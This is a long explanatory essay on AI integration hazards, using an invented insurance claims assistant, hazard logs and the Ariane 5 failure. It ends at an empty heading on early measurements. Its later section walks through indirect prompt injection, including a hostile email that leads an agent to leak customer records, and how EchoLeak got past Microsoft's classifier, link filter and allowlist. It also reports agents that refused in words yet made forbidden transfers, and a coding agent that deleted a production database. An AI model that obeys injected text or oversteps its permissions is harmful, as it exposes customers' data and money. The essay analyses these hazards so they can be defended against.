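# AI integration hazards that neither the model provider nor the deployer records

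## The parties to an AI system and the records they keep of hazards

A commercial AI system is usually the work of more than one organisation. One company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, others connect the model to databases, outside services and ordinary software, and a business then uses the resulting system. Some hazards, called integration hazards, arise from the assembled system and the way people use it, not from any single part. In fields such as defence and health care, engineers keep a running record of a system's hazards, called a hazard log, so that somebody deals with each one. Whether an integration hazard is recorded depends on who keeps records and what those records cover.

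### An insurer's claims assistant

An insurer might use an AI assistant for small household claims. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up customer files, sends replies and starts small payments. A customer writes that a power cut has spoiled £200 of food, and attaches a receipt.

The assistant is built around a model, a program that produces text in response to text and gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. The model alone cannot open a mailbox or move money, so the software around it, called the scaffolding, does that. The scaffolding copies the customer's mail into the model's input, adds standing instructions that the insurer's engineers wrote, and runs the model. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the customer files for a policy number. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the policy to the model's input and runs the model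 again. Fetching records at the time of use in this way is called retrieval. The next output may be a request to pay £200, and the one after that a letter to the customer. The customer database, the payment service and the outgoing mail are tools, meaning services that the model can call through the scaffolding. The model's outputs determine the next step, and the loop runs until the claim is finished. A model with scaffolding that works towards a goal in this way is called an agent.

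*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same exchange, in which a coordinating wrapper sends its purpose to an outside model provider, receives text and tool instructions, and then accepts or rejects them. Model output therefore becomes a payment only when the wrapper acts on it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* focuses on the result, saying that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment, though the term has no legal definition.

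Insurers already run systems close to this one. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. Of its seven agents, one plans the work; others check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and data security; one calculates the payout; and the last writes a summary for a member of staff, who decides on the payment. Some systems go further, with agents that read unstructured emails and can in many cases trigger payments and customer notifications, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*.

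They are probably still ahead of the typical insurer. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that 38% of respondents used retrieval and that only 84 of the 957 uses they reported involved agents.

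### Who supplies and runs the parts

The model provider trains the model and supplies it to others. It chooses the training data, the behaviour that training rewards, the tests it runs before release and when a new version replaces the old one. It makes these choices for all its customers at once, without taking an insurer's payment limit into account.

A tool supplier offers a service, connector or data source that the model can call. In the example, the supplier is the company behind the payment service. The company decides what the service does on request, what the service checks first, and how to describe the service to the software that calls it.

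The integrator assembles the AI system by choosing the model and the tools, writing the standing instructions, deciding which records go into the model's input, and setting the points at which the scaffolding must stop and wait for a person.

The deployer, here the insurer, uses the finished system under its own authority. It decides which claims the assistant handles, how much it may pay, and how many staff oversee it. The same company can make these choices differently for different products. Allianz keeps a person involved in payment decisions on spoiled food claims in Australia, while its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025.

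Users are the customers who write in and the staff who work with the assistant. They choose what to send, how often to send it, and how much to rely on the responses. They don't design any part of the system, but they supply most of the model's input.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and gives OpenAI as an example of a research lab that is also a model provider and chatbot deployer. The search started from 36 model providers, so the map covers those companies more densely than businesses at the far end of the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in the EU's AI Act between model providers, system providers and deployers.

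Several of the combinations occur in insurance. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) reports that the American insurer Travelers built a voice assistant for car claims on OpenAI's models, which makes Travelers both integrator and deployer. State Farm, another American insurer, joined OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, so the model provider also supplies part of the scaffolding. When Allianz announced its partnership with the model provider Anthropic, it described the two companies as building AI together, which makes it hard to tell which is the integrator. When insurers buy a finished product, as many do for general office work, the seller makes the integrator's choices.

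The list of parts can also change once the system is running. The Model Context Protocol (2024) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Under it, the scaffolding requests a list of tools from a supplier's server and passes it to the model. If the list changes later, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one. A draft of the Model Context Protocol adds that the set of tools may change over time and may differ with the caller's permissions. The claims assistant could therefore gain a tool without anyone at the insurer changing the code. An integrator that anticipates this can prevent it by accepting only the tools on its own list.

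### Harm, hazard, cause, risk and control

Safety engineers distinguish between harm and hazards. Harm is the damage itself, such as a customer's £200 going to a stranger. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under certain surrounding conditions. In the example, the hazard is that the assistant can pay money into an account that nobody has matched to the policyholder. This hazard exists even if no money has gone astray. The surrounding condition might be a fraudster writing in the customer's name, or simply a customer mistyping an account number.

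A cause is whatever creates the hazard. Here the cause is that the payment service accepts any valid account number and the integrator added no check. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same hazard carries less risk if the assistant can pay at most £200 than if it can pay £20,000. A control is a measure that removes the hazard or lowers the risk. For example, the scaffolding could block payments to any account not in the customer's file.

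*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses "hazard" to mean a system state that can lead to losses under worst-case conditions. The first hazard it lists is an AI system whose technical permissions exceed what its task requires. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, uses the word more loosely, defining its hazard log as a list of potential harms such as severe bias and privacy violations. The stricter sense is more useful here. A term like "privacy violation" doesn't indicate which part of a design to examine, but an engineer can search a design for a dangerous state before any customer has lost money and can say what would remove it.

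Organisations often use a grid to compare risks. The UK Core hazard log, which covers health software, combines five levels of likelihood with five of consequence to give a rating from 1 to 5, where 5 is unacceptable. The rating helps with deciding which hazards to deal with first, but it doesn't distinguish a minor harm of very high likelihood from a catastrophic one of very low likelihood, because both are rated 3.

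### What a hazard log contains

The fullest public account of the practice is probably the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), guidance for military equipment projects. It calls for a log of conceivable harm as well as harm that has already occurred. Each entry has a reference number, a description of the components and states that make up the hazard, the accidents it could lead to, their severity and probability, and either the action that reduces the risk or the reason for taking none. An entry for the hazard above might look like this.

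| Field | Example entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-014 |
| Hazard | The assistant can pay into an account that nobody has matched to the policyholder |
| Possible harm | A customer's claim money goes to someone else |
| Causes | The payment service accepts any valid account number; the scaffolding makes no check |
| Risk before controls | Medium likelihood, significant consequence |
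| Controls and their owners | Scaffolding refuses accounts not on file (integrator); staff telephone the customer before changing an account on file (claims department) |
| Status | Open until a test of the first control succeeds |
| Evidence | Design document, test report, date of last review |

A hazard log entry exists so that people act on the hazard and can later show what they did. A safety committee can use the log to see which hazards are still open, and an auditor can trace who accepted a risk, when and why. For the same reason, the Ministry tells its projects never to delete an entry, but to close it and write down the justification. The Ministry also holds that a hazard usually has no single owner below the person with overall authority, because its controls are of different kinds. Instead, each control has its own owner, which might be the contractor for a design change or the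 user for a working procedure.

The guidance also tells staff to set up the log after they have defined the system and its boundaries, so the log excludes anything outside those boundaries from the start. Staff then update the log when an analysis or an incident reveals something new, including after a change to the design, the procedures or the operating environment. Under that rule, they would have to revisit the claims assistant's log when the model version changes or a new tool is connected.

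The Ministry also wants one log that every party with a genuine need can read, whoever runs it. If a hazard turns out to be another project's responsibility, staff pass the information on and record that they did. This is easier where one customer oversees the whole programme. In English health care, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that one standard binds the makers of health software and the other binds the organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the supplier's safety documents, including its hazard log, to be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed risk assessment.

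AI companies and their customers also keep records, though less uniform ones. Model providers publish test results in system cards or model cards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety arguments for the most advanced models rely on tests at the point of release, whereas older industries also use evidence from a system's whole life. Among deployers, Allianz says it registers every AI use early and documents its risks at each stage, under headings such as privacy, data quality and IT security. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on research at the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet says that model providers map broad pathways to harm, more specific scenarios come further down the chain, and deployers do something closer to filling in a form.

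*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a risk register, the wider business form of a hazard log, for organisations that use agents. Its categories are broad enough to cover faulty tools and outside manipulation. The paper suggests, as one helpful test, keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This test keeps the register short and credible, but it conflicts with the Ministry's rule about harm that has not happened yet. It could also exclude a hazard specific to one insurer's combination of parts, which is unlikely to have been written about.

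### Complete logs and a missing entry

Suppose that every organisation behind the claims assistant keeps an accurate log that covers every hazard inside the boundary it has drawn. Entry H-014 would still be in none of these logs. The model provider has logged what it found when testing the model, but none of its tests involved this insurer's payment service. The payment company has logged the ways its service might mishandle a valid order, assuming that whoever places the order has already checked the payee. The insurer's claims department has a log from the years when clerks made the payments, and a clerk would have noticed an unfamiliar account.

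The case is invented, but people who work with such systems describe the same gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a safe agent needs safely designed prompts, tools and environment as well as a safe model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single actor in the supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. Users know best what they will do with it, but may not know of limitations that others identified earlier in the chain. In 2025 NHS England put its two standards to 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of the groups found critical gaps, including in AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and work across organisations. These findings are professional judgements about what the standards lack, and the focus groups did not count missed hazards.

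A hazard can therefore go unrecorded even when each party's log is complete by that party's own standards. The questions to settle are which party's analysis could have found the hazard, why no one recorded it, and who should be responsible for it once someone does.

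## What makes a hazard one of integration

The hazard in entry H-014, the unmatched payee account, arises because neither the payment service nor the scaffolding checks the payee. A clerk who checks payees can safely use the same payment service, and the same scaffolding could safely feed a service that compares the account holder's name with the policyholder's.

An integration hazard exists in the assembled system and its use but in none of the parts alone. The parts include the people who use the system and the conditions they use it in. To test for an integration hazard, an engineer removes a part, or replaces it with another that does the job differently, and sees whether the hazard disappears. If it does, and no part violated its own specification, the hazard comes from the combination. A specification here means whatever the part's maker has committed to in writing, such as a technical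 document, a contract or a published list of limits.

A hazard is one of integration only if there are at least two parts where a change to either one would remove it. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a valve with sharp edges that can cut whoever handles it. That hazard belongs to the valve alone, even if the valve met its specification, because taking the valve away removes the hazard and no change to the rest of the plant would. H-014 meets the condition because either a different payment service or a check in the scaffolding would remove the hazard.

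### Safety as a property of the system

The definition rests on Leveson's view that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. A component can therefore do something disastrous without failing, if its requirements call for it. Leveson calls an accident of this kind a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

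Leveson's example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they deployed during the descent. The software was written to requirements that treated such signals as proof of landing, so it shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

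The same reasoning applies to organisations. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, separate groups had decided on ship design, harbour design, traffic schedules and operations without knowing how their choices affected one another. This is a less clear example than the lander, because the crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. But the open doors alone did not sink the ship, since a sister ship had earlier made the crossing safely with its doors open.

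Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. Firing a gun may be safe in an empty desert but is unsafe in a crowded shopping mall, though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Engineers therefore cannot show that a system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation, although they can usually trace a system's hazard down to the behaviour of its components. Leveson still wants engineers to control individual components as well as their interactions, so component tests still have some value.

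*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that complex systems often fail when features that are safe independently come into conflict. Suppose the insurer fixes H-014 by making the scaffolding refuse any account that is not in the customer's file. Later the insurer adds a tool that lets the assistant update customers' contact and bank details from their mail. Each feature is sensible on its own, but together they let an unchecked account number enter the file and then pass the check.

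### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shows how a hazard of this kind can get through careful engineering. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the figures to the main computer. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

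One function in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this. The project kept the function anyway, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

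The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value could not get that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

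Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those three, including this one, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

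That omission also explains why testing missed the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but not under Ariane 5 flight conditions, because the specification did not contain them. Simulations of the whole flight used the right trajectory but replaced the unit with a software stand-in, partly because the project considered the unit already qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments for the stand-in, but saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

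The hazard passes the replacement test because it disappears if the unit goes back to Ariane 4 or if Ariane 5 gets a unit that keeps sending its best estimate after an error. The Board said the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". Yet in its formal conclusion, the Board blamed specification and design errors in the unit's software, which sounds like a description of a defective part.

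The unit did what its specification required, but that specification was wrong for Ariane 5. An integration hazard can therefore involve a mistake, which in this case several organisations made together when they agreed on what the specification would leave out.

### Model, harness and environment

AI companies reuse models far more widely than the Ariane programme reused its software, since one model may go into thousands of products. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, offer a way to describe what changes from one product to the next. They write an agentic system as

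S = (M, H, E)

where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment. The harness, their word for the scaffolding, determines which actions the model can request, what information it receives, and which requests go through. It also handles permissions, memory and logging. The environment is whatever the actions affect, such as files, databases and mailboxes, and it stays changed afterwards.

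The same notation describes an agent's loop. At step t, the harness builds an observation oₜ for the model from the environment's state sₜ and the history so far. The model may return an action request aₜ. If the harness runs the request, the environment may move to a new state sₜ₊₁, which the harness uses to build the next observation.

In the claims assistant, the model provider supplies M. The integrator builds H, including the list of tools and the payment limit. E contains the customer files, the bank accounts, the mailbox and the customers who write to it. H-014 describes a state of E that the system can reach because of how H is built.

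A test of M alone gives the model a prompt and judges the answer. It leaves out which actions are available, what text the tools and files will add to the input, whether the harness would have blocked a bad request, and what earlier steps have left behind. It also treats all bad outputs as recoverable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but not an email that an agent has already sent.

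Bisconti and colleagues also ran the same models in different harnesses. In their scenarios, a simulated office worker first asks for harmless edits to files, then for one that weakens a safeguard, such as removing human approval from a release procedure. The agent fails only if the file ends up in the unsafe state. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1% of scenarios in the basic harness, which can only list, read and write files, and in 3.8% in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

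The apparent large gain in safety comes mostly from inactivity, since the agent rarely made the harmless edits in the second harness either. On a score that also rewards useful work, it fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly, from 20.5% to 24.4%, in Anthropic's Claude Code, but that is a difference of a few scenarios that each ran only once. The experiment shows that the harness can greatly change a model's measured safety, though the first result is its only clear example.

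### Defects, misuse and misconfiguration

Integration hazards differ from three more familiar problems in what has departed from a written requirement.

| Kind of problem | Example in the claims assistant | What departs from a written requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model defect | The model misreads printed amounts far more often than its provider states | The model |
| Deliberate misuse | A customer sends a forged receipt | The customer's conduct |
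| Misconfiguration | An engineer enters a payment limit of £2,000 where the design says £200 | The setting |
| Integration hazard | The assistant can pay an account nobody has matched to the policyholder | Nothing |

A model defect is present wherever the model is used, so the provider can find it without knowing about any insurer. A misconfiguration has a known repair because the design already specifies the right setting. No design document specifies the right behaviour for H-014, so somebody has to decide what it is.

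Misuse describes what a person does, not the state of a system. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit or accidentally trigger, and reserve "attack" for intentional acts. By that definition, a fraudster can exploit H-014 and an honest customer can trigger it with a typing error. The fraudster's act is misuse, but H-014 is still an integration hazard.

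*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a similar list: user misuse, model misalignment, system errors and flaws in the design of the deployment. It adds that model behaviours that carry no risk in isolation can become a problem inside a larger workflow. Such a behaviour could fall under two of the listed categories or none, depending on what each party was supposed to deliver.

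### Hard cases

A model may have a weakness that does no harm until somebody connects a tool. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked two open models to handle bank transfers. The rules forbade transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. They kept the prompts and rules the same and changed only whether the model had a transfer tool. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules. With it, the model attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of request. In one example, a model refused a request for $2,000 in chat but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

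The contrast is less sharp for the other model, Mistral 7B, whose written answers broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, so a test on text would have given some warning. Both models are old, but newer work has found the same gap. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues compared harmful requests in chat with matching requests to a model that had tools, across finance, health care, education and law. Of the requests that five open models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. The researchers reworded the requests to mention the tools, so the new wording may explain part of the difference. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found refusals and forbidden actions in the same response. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in words.

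Removing the tool ends this hazard, but so does substituting a model whose refusals carry over to its actions, so whether it is an integration hazard depends on what the provider promised. If the provider offered the model for conversation only, the model meets its specification and the hazard arises from combining it with the tool. If the provider sells the model for use in agents and states that it will not carry out harmful requests, the model is defective. The second case will probably become more common as more providers sell models for agents.

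Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause, and their findings fit neither description perfectly. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. An integrator could also reduce the problem by adding safety reminders to the standing instructions, which cut the rate from 25% to 3% in one model but only from 63% to 39% in another.

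A badly set permission is often plain misconfiguration, but it can also be an integration hazard. Suppose an insurer's assistant can read every customer's file when it needs only the claimant's. If the insurer's design limits the assistant to the claimant's file, an engineer has made an error and can correct it. But the database may grant full access by default, as its documentation says, and the integrator may never have written down a limit. Every part then conforms to its specification, and the assistant can still copy one customer's details into a letter to another. Natanzi and Tang note that retrieval with overly broad access can leak private records even when the model itself is safe.

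Public reports of incidents seldom give enough detail to show whether the hazard was one of integration. Bisconti and colleagues cite a report that a coding agent used its access to cloud infrastructure to delete the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. To classify that event, one would need to know whether anyone had decided beforehand what the agent should be able to delete.

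In the last case, a customer asks whether the policy covers food spoiled by a planned power cut, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The customer buys replacements and cannot recover the cost. If the model had the correct policy wording in its input and misread it, the problem is mainly the model's. But the search may have fetched last year's wording, because the document store keeps old versions and nobody asked for a date filter. The store, the search and the model may then all have worked as specified.

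The harm also requires the customer to rely on the answer. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that repeated good experiences can make people rely on a system more than they should, and that retrieved documents can lend authority to a conclusion the documents do not support. A quotation from the policy might help the customer notice the error, but it might also make the wrong answer more convincing. Having staff confirm decisions about cover would be a more reliable control and would not require changing the model. Even when the model is at fault, the hazard is partly one of integration, because the same wrong answer does much less damage if somebody checks it.

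### Whether every AI hazard is one of integration

The definition could be read as covering every AI hazard, which would make the word "integration" redundant. A model stored on a disk harms nobody, so any AI hazard needs something more, even if only a screen and a reader. Leveson's column supports this reading, since it holds that only the whole system that software controls can be unsafe, not the software itself.

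Some hazards depend more than others on a particular combination of parts. An engineer can estimate how much by keeping one part and changing the others. In the *Boiling the Frog* experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed in more than 90% of scenarios in each of the three harnesses it ran in, so an integrator choosing among those harnesses can treat the hazard as coming from the model. In H-014, by contrast, a flawless model would be just as likely to pass on the customer's account number, so only a change elsewhere in the system would help.

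Evidence suggests that differences in scaffolding matter less than one might expect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The type of scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the three kinds of scaffolding made almost no difference on average.

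But the averages hid some large effects. One kind of scaffolding divides a question among several calls to the model, and most of those calls omitted the multiple-choice options. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this omission lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Neither change could have been predicted from the model's direct score or the scaffolding's average. Gringras also measured answers, not actions, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence about hazards that involve payments or permissions.

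Hazards are better separated by whether any part breaches its specification than by degree alone. If a model falls short of what its provider promised, the provider's tests should reveal it, and the provider has a reason to record it. But if every part meets its specification, every party's checks can pass while the hazard remains. Such hazards are a subset of those that need more than one part, and they are the ones ordinary quality control is least likely to catch.

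The weakness of this reply is that it depends on good specifications. As Leveson observes, a component with no requirements cannot fail, because any behaviour is acceptable. A provider that promises very little could therefore get its own defects classed as integration hazards. The Ariane partners unintentionally did something similar when they left the trajectory out of the specification. The Board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of the limits on its use, which in this case would have exposed the mismatch. An equally explicit statement of what the model can safely do with tools would settle most disputes about the claims assistant. Where a specification omits a condition, it is safer to log the hazard as one of integration and name the missing condition in the entry, so that somebody has to supply it.

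## Instructions hidden in the data an assistant reads

Anyone who knows the insurer's email address can put text into the claims assistant's input. Most of that text will be about spoiled food, but a sender can also tell the assistant to do something the insurer never wanted. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a stored document. Indirect prompt injection is probably the best documented integration hazard, with public cases, several large tests and a long debate about whether it can be fixed.

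### One sequence of text

A model receives the insurer's standing instructions, the policy and the customer's mail as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably rank those instructions by source.

Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name, and a badly written site passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the site's command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the entry can never run as a command.

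Models have no equivalent remedy, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can label part of the input as data, but the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model might not act on it.

The weakness is hard to separate from what makes the models useful. A customer may write, "I am in hospital, so please send the letter to my daughter's address." That sentence is both data about the claim and an instruction, and the insurer may well want the assistant to act on it. A rule against following any instruction in a customer's message would prevent the assistant from doing much of its work.

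The vocabulary is unsettled. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards body NIST, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that make an agent take harmful actions. Willison complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something embarrassing, and so dismiss prompt injection as the model provider's problem. To give the field a common language, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks in November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, with comments open until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses "SI systems" where earlier NIST publications said AI. An insurer would still have to translate these categories into hazards, because it can't tell from an attacker's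 goal which state of the claims assistant is dangerous.

### A hostile mail to the claims assistant

Injected text does little harm to a model that only answers questions about text its user pastes in. But retrieval adds documents the user did not choose and may never read, and tools turn the model's output into actions. David C suggests estimating the potential damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

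Suppose an email arrives that looks like an ordinary claim but contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The scaffolding copies the whole email into the model's input. The model outputs a request to search for other customers' records, and the scaffolding runs it because the request has the right format and the assistant has permission to search. With the records now in its input, the model writes a reply that includes some of them, and the email tool sends it.

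The mailbox, the database and the mail tool have all handled valid requests, so their records show normal activity. Security specialists call a program like the assistant a confused deputy, because the attacker gets it to use privileges that the attacker lacks. Developers can repair older programs of this kind, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

The hazard passes the replacement test for integration hazards because it disappears if the database returns only the claimant's file, or if staff send all the letters. Whether any part has breached its specification depends on what the model provider promised. If the provider has stated that about one attack in a hundred succeeds, a model that fails at that rate is performing as described.

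### Three conditions for data theft

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The claims assistant meets all three because it can open customer files, reads mail from strangers, and sends replies.

Removing any one of these three conditions blocks this route. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker's instructions never reach the model, and without a way to send data out the data stays inside the company. Other harms remain, depending on which condition the insurer removes.

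| Condition removed | How the insurer could remove it | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant has no access to customer files | A hostile mail causes a payment or distorts the decision on a claim |
| Untrusted content | Customers choose from fixed options, and the assistant reads none of their own words or documents | Ordinary errors and misuse by staff |
| A way to send data out | Staff check and send everything that leaves the company | The assistant alters a record or gives staff a misleading summary |

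Removing untrusted content would defeat the purpose of an assistant that reads mail. Such content is also harder to remove than it seems, because a customer's email is still untrusted after someone saves it in the customer's file, and the assistant may retrieve it months later.

Software companies usually respond by blocking the route through which stolen data leaves. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly this way. For the claims assistant, sending replies only to the address on file would not be enough, because the attacker may be a genuine policyholder whose own address is on file. A person or ordinary software would also have to check whose details the letter contains.

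Willison's three conditions describe only data theft. To steal £200, an attacker needs only untrusted content and an assistant with permission to pay. An insurer that relied on the conditions alone could therefore leave entry H-014, the unmatched payee account, unchanged.

Users can easily meet all three conditions by accident. One supplier's connector may read private files, another's may fetch web pages and a third's may send messages, and each may be reasonable by itself. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging users to mix such tools, and points out that a vendor cannot protect people from a combination they assembled themselves. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official connector could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

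### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. It answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files, including messages from outside the company. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider use Copilot to extract confidential data by sending one email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how an email sent to an employee could make Copilot leak confidential information. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval could fetch the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put confidential details in a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, sending the details out with the request. The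 employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but missed an email written as though to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed some ways of writing them. The software could load content only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, so it passed the data on.

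This last gap is the clearest example of an integration hazard. The Teams service was meant to fetch outside pages, and a list of approved addresses would naturally include Microsoft's own. The hazard came from combining the two with an assistant that read mail from strangers. The other two gaps look more like defects, although nobody expects a classifier to catch everything.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which took five months to fix it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. It finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix, and that the delay was partly due to the time it took to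 find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft controlled the assistant, the mail software, the Teams service and the list of approved addresses, whereas an insurer would have to find and brief the right teams at several companies.

EchoLeak is good evidence of a hazard, although there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* repeats Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected. It also warns that the default settings had very likely left organisations exposed, and that the flaw could leak anything in Copilot's input, including chat history and retrieved files. Aim has an interest in this warning because it sells protection against such attacks, but SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which is in the critical range.

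Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his list of earlier demonstrations supports that description. EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to click on anything or direct the assistant to a hostile document.

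Similar flaws have since appeared in the same product. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that could let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through a specially made link. The security company Varonis discovered it, and Microsoft patched it. Microsoft patched another flaw found by Varonis in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). In both cases the hostile text arrived in a link, so a defence that screened only incoming mail would have missed it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) files SearchLeak under command injection, a category that covers failures to neutralise special characters in a command. This classification is close to the comparison David C warns against, since ordinary language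 has no special characters to neutralise.

### Early measurements

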